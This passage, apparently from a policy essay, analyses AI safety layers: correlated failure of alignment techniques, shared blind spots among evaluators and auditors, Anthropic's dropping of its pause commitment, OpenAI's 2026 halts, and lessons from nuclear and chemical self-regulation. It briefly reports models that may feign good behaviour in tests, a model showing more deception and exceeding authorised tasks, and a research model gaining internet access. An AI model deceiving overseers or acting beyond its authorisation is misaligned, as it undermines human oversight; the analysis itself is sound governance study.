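The first three techniques are the cheapest to use, and their weak points overlap almost completely. Every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. By this count, adding the other two to human feedback covers none of its weak points. Debate and representation engineering share only one weak point, generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research into combining them. They conclude that catastrophic risk may be much higher than it seems if developers rely on the cheap techniques. They also argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can deserve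 priority over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest.

These verdicts are a rough guide. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and they ran no experiments. Each verdict shows whether a technique might fail in a given condition, but not how likely it is to fail. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different models, in which case using both would help. Some verdicts are also unsettled. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying discussion that it may be prone to both.

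Dung and Mai also left out safety evaluations, monitoring and governance, which they think are promising additions because these measures differ so much from training methods. That is plausible, since an order to withdraw a model works regardless of how its developer trained it. But evaluations may be less independent of training, because a model that feigns good behaviour in training could do the same in a test, and both would then fail for the same reason. Some of the same questions arise about the organisations that do the checking.

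### What evaluators, auditors and regulators have in common

An evaluator, an auditor and a regulator may come from three different organisations and still all depend on the developer's own records. An auditor in Illinois will work largely from documents that the developer supplies. California's attorney general can read the developer's published summary of its risk assessments. If the developer never recorded a failed test, neither the auditor nor the attorney general is likely to learn of it from these documents. A fault in the software that logs the tests would be enough to cause this, even if nobody lied.

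Evaluators may also use the same tests. Common tests let people compare companies and save each evaluator from inventing its own, but a danger the tests don't cover will get past everyone who uses them. A second evaluator who repeats the developer's tests can catch mistakes in how the developer ran them, but not in what the developer chose to test.

Layers can also fail together if they depend on the same source of money. If a developer pays both its outside evaluator and its auditor, both have a reason to avoid findings that might lose them the next contract. A regulator funded by fees from a few developers could face similar pressure. Public funding doesn't fully solve the problem, since one budget cut could weaken both a government's testing body and its enforcement staff.

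*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a related point about software security, where companies now use AI models to write code, defend it and search it for flaws. Under a long-standing engineering standard, reviewers count as independent if they are separate from the developer in technical work, management and finance. But a reviewer can meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model as the developer, in which case both may overlook the same flaws. Ghanem concludes that people should measure independence rather than infer it from an organisation chart. One way is to compare how often a reviewer misses flaws the developer introduced with how often it misses flaws someone else planted. If it misses the developer's flaws more often, the two share blind spots. Ghanem hypothesises that AI systems in all three roles fail together, but says this still needs testing.

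The beta-factor model shows why sources outside the shared cause of failure are valuable. If an evaluator, an auditor and a regulator each overlook a danger 10% of the time, and a fifth of these oversights come from gaps in the developer's records, which all three rely on, then all three overlook it about 2.05% of the time. If an employee also knows about the danger first hand but would report it only 30% of the time, it stays hidden in 2.05% × 0.7 ≈ 1.44% of cases.

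Removing the auditor from this group raises the figure to about 1.85%. Removing the employee's legal protection, so that they never come forward, raises it to 2.05%. The auditor notices the danger three times as often as the employee reports it, but losing the employee raises the figure more because the employee does not depend on the records. These numbers are invented and hold only if somebody acts on any warning. Even so, they suggest that legislators who rank components by how often each one works could cut the wrong one. New York's removal of the whistleblower section from its bill may have done little harm if existing labour law covers the same reports, as the bill's sponsor said. If that law has gaps, the harm could be larger than the section's modest role would suggest.

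Checkers who use different methods also have less in common. An evaluator who tests a model and an auditor who reads the company's files may find different things difficult. Ghanem cites work by the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, who showed that deliberately different methods can in principle fail together even less often than independent ones, if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A legislature that wants several checks therefore has a reason to ask for different kinds of evidence as well as different organisations.

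### Can an extra layer make things worse?

In all these calculations except those where people vote, an added backup does no harm. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disputed this for human organisations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US experts urged nuclear sites to hire more guards. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that more guards could leave the sites less secure, for three reasons.

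Sagan called one of them common-mode error, in which an added part brings down the whole system. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) retells his example of aircraft engines. Each extra engine makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because a recruit may work for the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's guards killed her in 1984. One had joined recently, but the other had served her for years, so the case shows the danger of insiders more clearly than the danger of adding guards.

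Sagan's other reasons concern how people respond to backup. In social shirking, each person does less because they expect someone else to do the job. In overcompensation, people feel safer and take more risks, which can cancel the safety that the extra layer was supposed to add.

All three could occur in an AI regime. Every outside evaluator with deep access to a model is another person someone might steal it from. An auditor may skim a test report because a government body has already reviewed it. Managers may approve a riskier release because they expect the outside checks to catch any problem. If these effects are strong, removing a component could make the others work better.

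The main dispute is over how strong these effects are. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that Sagan's pessimistic result depended on an assumption about shirking. Sagan's illustration starts with one guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another is added. Protection then peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each addition instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, protection rises to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100%. There was no public data to determine which curve was right, but Bunn doubted that protection would collapse, because experienced operators around the world employ large guard forces.

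Bunn added that extra people can make their colleagues more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and reinforcements might persuade them to stay. With a larger force, a plant can also require two people for any critical task, which makes a lone traitor less dangerous. Similarly, a tester at an AI company may be more willing to report a bad result if an outside auditor is likely to back it up. The audit would then lead the tester to do more instead of shirking, which would make the audit and the tester's work complements.

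In Ghaffarzadegan's summary of the exchange, George Apostolakis doubted that guards count as redundant parts, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job, and Ted Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan's own computer simulation supported Sagan in part. It showed that security could fall as the force grew if some recruits were traitors, and that shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to traitors. However, the simulation held the capacity to supervise guards fixed while their number rose, and much of the result follows from that assumption. This suggests that the danger for an AI regime lies in adding checkers faster than anyone can vet and supervise them.

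Bunn wanted to settle the question with evidence from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage to test their defences. But guards are less likely to shirk when they know a test is under way. In an AI regime, a regulator could avoid this problem by planting known errors in some test records without saying which. It could then compare how many errors auditors find when they believe an evaluator has already checked the records with how many they find when they believe nobody has.

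## Do evaluations work if nothing obliges the developer to act on them?

Test results, like audit findings, prevent harm only if someone acts on them. The first company safety frameworks tried to settle that response in advance with if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, the company had to put specified safeguards in place or, if it couldn't, pause. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the earliest framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but kept its evaluations.

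The if-then design suited a company writing rules for risks that did not exist yet. In 2023 language models did little more than chat, and Anthropic (2026) says it wanted stricter safeguards to take effect as new abilities appeared. It also hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards sooner, and that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act.

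### From a test result to a pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version with the pause commitment. It called for full testing whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one fully tested. Testers then tried to draw out dangerous abilities from a version of the model without its safety training, since an attacker might get around that training or steal the model. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

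Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the model was far enough below each threshold. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, so an inconclusive test had the same effect as a bad result. This rule made the process less dependent on good tests. It affected a decision in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters against weapons-related requests and protection against theft by non-state attackers, although it was unsure whether its models had reached the threshold.

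If the required safeguards weren't ready, managers could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If that wasn't possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause training any equally capable model until the security was in place. The policy described the harsher steps as rarely necessary.

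Removing the pause commitment leaves most of this process working. Testers still run the evaluations, managers still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and engineers still add whatever safeguards they can build in time. The only change is that the developer no longer promises to pause when engineers can't build the required safeguards in time. This matters mainly for thresholds whose safeguards are very expensive or don't exist yet, and those thresholds concern the most dangerous models.

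### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) rewrote the whole document.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To explain publicly whether the benefits of its models justify their risks |
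| Safeguards not ready in time | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model, deletion of its weights or a pause in training | No general duty to stop; a duty to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Less careful competitors | A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards | Anthropic recommends the strongest safeguards to the whole industry and does not promise to follow them alone |
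| Security against theft by states | Required, at a minimum, for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress | Recommended to the industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic had made the risks of misaligned models acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Work on listed safety goals, once a model could compress two years of AI progress into one |
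| Public reporting | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports when a model is deployed | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some models used only inside the company |
| Plans | Safeguards for later thresholds, many of them undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its own procedures | The same check, plus a review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions |

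Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it was already using. It promised to keep the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, so an evaluation that finds dangerous knowledge of biology still has a consequence.

Anthropic's pause commitment was conditional from the beginning, which matters to the argument about what the company gave up. Under the footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund trace this escape clause back to the 2023 policy, which allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency".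 Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, which made the commitment easier to escape after 2024.

Even so, version 3.0 changed the policy's default, as Williams and Freund point out. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The default matters because companies know little about one another's unreleased models and security, and when Anthropic is unsure about a competitor, it now keeps the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones.

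The remaining duties to delay also don't cover the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched them.

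Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is the fourth revision since February. None of the revisions restored the pause commitment, though version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may still choose to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic from outside its management, demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 weakened an internal check by requiring fully unredacted reports to go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, so fewer people can notice a misleading redaction. The rest of the staff with regular clearance still get a version with minimal redactions.

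Anthropic has also redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice since version 3.0. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would be without them, as long as the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. It reasoned that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace might just continue. The new definition is reasonable, but Anthropic adopted it while its models were approaching the threshold. The company did make the change public, in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

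### The two arguments for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that society's risk depends on every developer, so if one stops and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that stopped would also fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. However, Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company favoured a pause if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same conditions.

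The argument is strongest where the required safeguard would take years. For its highest AI research threshold, Version 2.2 required protection against theft by states. The research institute RAND describes a still higher level of security, against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. A company that made its training conditional on meeting that standard could be promising to leave the field. The argument is weaker for a pause of a few weeks to finish a filter, but Anthropic removed the general commitment to pause in both cases.

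OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made their safeguards depend on competitors too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

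OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old footnote but usefully adds a minimum. Google DeepMind's is closer to Anthropic's new policy. But a minimum set by the least careful competitor can be very low, and a company that only has to do slightly better can lower its safeguards almost to that competitor's level. If all three companies rely on such clauses, one reckless release could weaken safeguards at each of them, a common-cause failure of policies that look like separate protections.

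Anthropic's other argument is that the company has a reason not to find that a model has crossed a threshold when that finding would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that staff writing a risk assessment under the old policy would have felt constant pressure to conclude either that the model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. The pause commitment would then lead staff to evaluate models less honestly, so the commitment and the evaluations would partly conflict.

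The tests leave room for judgement. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with real materials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Something similar happened with AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold.

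None of this proves that a wish to avoid the consequences affected any decision. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which its policy did not require for a model below the threshold. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards on inconclusive evidence. Although they were expensive to build, it says it could do this without unreasonable disruption to its operations. This suggests that companies will admit to crossing a threshold when the consequences are manageable, and that the incentive to deny it becomes a problem when they are not.

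The company that would lose from a pause also decides whether a pause is due, which creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic removed the conflict by dropping the requirement to pause, but the requirement could be kept if someone else made the decision. Anthropic thinks the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether the arguments are adequate. It did not give any outside body that power over its own models, and says there are no well-established organisations or procedures even for reviewing Risk Reports.

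### How much was the pause commitment worth?

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change but later viewed it more favourably. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the earlier commitment, going ahead without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to its reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. They doubted that reporting high risk while defending a release would get the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without the added reporting.

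Critics argued that if collective action is the problem, then by its own reasoning Anthropic should advocate for regulation much more strongly than they had seen it do. They said the company could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. Some readers lost trust because Anthropic had let them think the pause commitment was firmer than it was.

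Their partial endorsement comes from comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but they expected it would not. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures, which they preferred to keeping a promise that nobody would honor.

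The disagreement depends largely on how likely Anthropic was to pause. Suppose testers detect a dangerous capability with probability 0.8. If the company has promised to pause, managers admit half the time that the model has crossed the threshold, and the company then keeps its promise with probability 0.9. The promise therefore stops the model 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of the time. Without the promise, managers have less to lose and admit the crossing 90% of the time, but someone still has to act on what they publish. If someone does so with probability a, the model is stopped with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × a. Disclosure alone does better only if a is above 0.5, which is a lot to expect when no US state law lets an official withdraw a model because of its risk.

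If Anthropic would have kept its promise only 20% of the time, the commitment stops the model 8% of the time, and disclosure does better if a is above about 0.11. All these numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the incentive can disagree about the rewrite. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and Karnofsky doubted that such a policy would make any leading company stop for long on its own. Someone who had believed the promise would see a much larger loss.

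The example leaves out what the commitment did before anyone reached a threshold. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters because staff knew that a launch depended on them. The threat of blocking a launch can have this effect even if the company probably wouldn't carry it out, as long as employees aren't sure of that. In Karnofsky's experience, it worked for ambitious but achievable goals, such as making the filters hard to bypass, and worked badly for goals that nobody knew how to meet. This supports keeping a binding consequence for failing to build safeguards that engineers can finish in months, even if a company drops it for safeguards that would take years.

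### Can publishing the results do the same job?

Risk Reports give outsiders more information than the old policy did. Each must assess the overall danger from the models it covers, including some that the public can't use, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic has to admit when a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, it must describe what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. According to Williams and Freund, no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

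A company can publish an alarming report, follow its policy exactly and release the model anyway. Disclosure prevents harm only if it changes what the company does before publication or leads someone else to act afterwards. Managers may choose a safer course because they would be embarrassed to defend a riskier one. The effect depends on how much outsiders can see, and Anthropic writes the reports, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the redactions are too heavy for readers to judge the conclusions.

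Anthropic has invited some outside reviews before it was required to. After one review, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expected Anthropic to revise the published version of its February report. This is a real effect of outside scrutiny, but correcting a report doesn't add a safeguard to a model.

The roadmap is better evidence that public goals can change what a company does. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method was to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.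 By April it had also launched the security research projects it had promised.

Nothing forced Anthropic to meet these targets, so the results show that a non-binding target can lead to useful safety work. However, the company chose goals it thought it could achieve, none of them required it to hold back a model, and it judged for itself whether it had met them. The results are therefore not evidence that disclosure would stop a profitable release.

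### The automated research threshold in November 2026

The new policy faced its first big test when Anthropic decided that AI was about to speed up its own development dramatically. Under version 3.4, the threshold for this is met if AI models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in AI capabilities in one year, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. For example, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power (hardware and better methods combined) by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

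*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's changing statements. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. On 26 October, in its first filing to sell shares to the public, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

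Outsiders had come close to the same view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. On 6 November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

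Crossing the threshold did not, by itself, require Anthropic to pause anything. It committed the company to the plans attached to the threshold:

- ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic tests of its models' behaviour and tendencies;
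- internal testing of its safeguards that outperforms the bug bounty programme;
- Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic had already reached the testing goal for its biological weapons filters. It said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

Version 2.2 might have required much more. Its highest AI research threshold also counted projected acceleration, but it measured progress differently, so the November finding might not have met it. If the finding had met it, Anthropic would have needed security capable of stopping state-level thieves before training or deploying a model at that level. Anthropic also expected to need a written case that it had made the risks from misaligned models acceptable. Without these, it would have had to stop, or use the escape clause and explain why. The rewrite replaced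 that choice with a list of projects that can continue alongside training.

Anthropic declared the threshold met when doing so no longer threatened a pause, which gives some support to the incentive argument. But the announcement appeared in a document for investors, and US securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important risks. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A binding legal duty may therefore have done more than the voluntary policy to prompt the disclosure.

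The declaration also left outsiders with little they could check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. The concern is legitimate because publishing methods for faster AI research could make the race worse. But disclosure is therefore least able to replace a binding rule at the threshold where the evidence is most sensitive.

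### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI held back a model and halted work several times in 2026, which shows that evaluations and incidents can change a developer's decisions without a government order. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

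On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding good results. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Because this second halt was a response to an incident, it did not depend on anyone deciding whether a test score had passed a threshold.

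*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what OpenAI changed afterwards. The company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Like Anthropic's old rule about inconclusive tests, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, but OpenAI still judges whether they have met it.

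Several pressures could explain these decisions, and the public evidence doesn't show which ones mattered. Managers may have worried about what they saw. California had required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks since January, and in June the federal government had restricted access to two Anthropic models, which showed it was willing to intervene. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and a business that lets it work unsupervised could suffer expensive damage.

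The stops also placed a fairly small burden on OpenAI. The September halt lasted 11 days, and the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so the burden was not trivial, but it was far smaller than waiting years for security against foreign governments would be. A model that can help an amateur produce a pathogen may still be honest, obedient and excellent at everything paying customers want. If the filter against that misuse wasn't ready, the developer would have much less commercial reason to hold the model back, and a binding commitment would matter more.

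## Do company commitments hold without a public enforcer?

A developer that has promised to wait for a filter, but would lose money by waiting, needs an outside reason to keep its promise. Rival companies could provide one by policing each other, as companies in several older industries have tried to do. Their experience gives some idea of how much an industry can achieve alone and what it needs from a state that can punish violators.

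Companies have a stake in their rivals' safety because customers and legislators may blame a whole industry for one company's disaster. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one US chemical firm harmed others in the industry, and that the harm was greater after a major crisis.

An industry association that could punish cheats might improve safety without the state, but its members would have no financial reason to require safeguards that cost them more than they save. Suppose four AI developers can each spend $100 million on a safeguard that cuts their own chance of causing a disaster from 2% to 1%. A disaster would cost the company responsible $6 billion and each of the other three $3 billion. The safeguard saves its buyer an expected $60 million, so no company would buy it alone. But each purchase saves the four companies a combined $150 million,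 so they would all gain from an agreement that made everyone buy it. Now suppose the disaster would also cost the public $100 billion. A safeguard that cut the risk by the same amount would then be worth buying for society even at $1 billion, but it would still save the companies only $150 million.

### The nuclear industry and its regulator

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the companies that ran US reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards across the industry. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first in-depth account of this self-regulation, found it surprisingly successful.

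On its own, INPO could teach, persuade and nag operators, and shame a badly run plant in front of its peers, but it could not close a plant. Gunningham and Sinclair, drawing on Rees's work, recount that some plants resisted all of this, and that after five years of frustration INPO turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency with the power to close them. The two organisations coordinated closely, so the pressure on a stubborn operator rose in steps, from advice and peer pressure through increasingly threatening letters to the threat of criminal penalties and closure. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, count two occasions on which INPO gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of them the commission ordered a shutdown.

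INPO and the commission complemented each other, because INPO was better placed to apply milder pressure and only the commission could apply the harshest. INPO made only two referrals in about twenty years, but every operator knew that it could make another. It is hard to say how much this knowledge improved safety, because INPO never operated without the commission behind it.

### Responsible Care and pollution

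The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had much weaker enforcement, and researchers could compare its members with firms that stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, launched it in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

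Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures, but each company chose its own targets, much as AI developers do in their safety frameworks. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

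King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and the type of chemicals it made. A plant that emitted more than predicted scored badly.

Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 the non-members began improving faster, while the members improved no faster than before.

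The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. This test was weak because most members had joined at the start, so it could detect a change only in the few that joined late or left early. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

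They suggest that the programme worked as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless firms look alike, so careless firms could benefit from its reputation without doing the work it required. Barnett and King found that one firm's accident did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Together with the pollution results, this may mean that Responsible Care protected the industry's reputation more than the environment, though members may also have become safer in ways that emissions data don't capture.

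### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

There is some evidence that company commitments have held without a public enforcer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 chemical plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Plants in the self-regulation programme had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but firms with dangerous plants may have been keener to join.

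The study used a feature of pollution law to separate the effect of joining the programme from firms' reasons for joining. Some firms had to cut certain hazardous air pollutants whether they joined or not, so the programme's pollution pledge added little to their costs, and membership brought good publicity. The equipment that removes these pollutants does not prevent falls or explosions, so if firms that joined for this reason had fewer accidents, the programme was probably the cause.

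By this method, Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that it was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and that there was no significant effect on fatal accidents alone. The estimate also implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, almost four times the rate at plants outside it. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large.

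The same economists also studied pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants over the same years and found that members did not reduce their toxic releases. A difference between research teams therefore does not fully explain the contrast with King and Lenox.

Their explanation is that the law and the market already made accidents expensive, so a firm that had fewer could expect to pay less in legal claims and insurance. Prevention was also fairly cheap, because much of it depended on managers paying attention, and workers had good reason to cooperate. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting toxic releases, by contrast, often meant buying equipment or redesigning a process, and several of the chemicals were unregulated,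 so a firm could spend a lot and save little. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation is best treated as a complement to regulation.

The industry later added outside checks. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that every participant needed independent certification from 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

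Certification meant that outsiders no longer had to rely only on companies' word for their progress, which makes it harder for a careless firm to pass as a careful one. But certification alone doesn't make pollution more expensive. If a company still chooses its own targets, a certifier can confirm that it follows its procedures while its emissions stay high.

### Which firms keep their promises?

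Members of the same programme may also differ in how seriously they take it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) asked when firms that promise to police themselves do so. They studied US industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised this under a federal policy that reduces penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations.

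Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on their promises if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. A firm that promises in order to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed, whereas regular inspections give it a continuing reason to keep its word. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked worst for the firms that most needed to change, a problem INPO also had with its weakest members.

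Regulators choose whom to watch, so part of the pattern could reflect differences between facilities that aren't in the data. Still, it supports Short and Toffel's conclusion that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. It also suggests that routine inspection may do more to make AI companies keep their promises than a threat made during a scandal. The US state AI laws provide little routine inspection, at least until Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

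### How far does this apply to AI developers?

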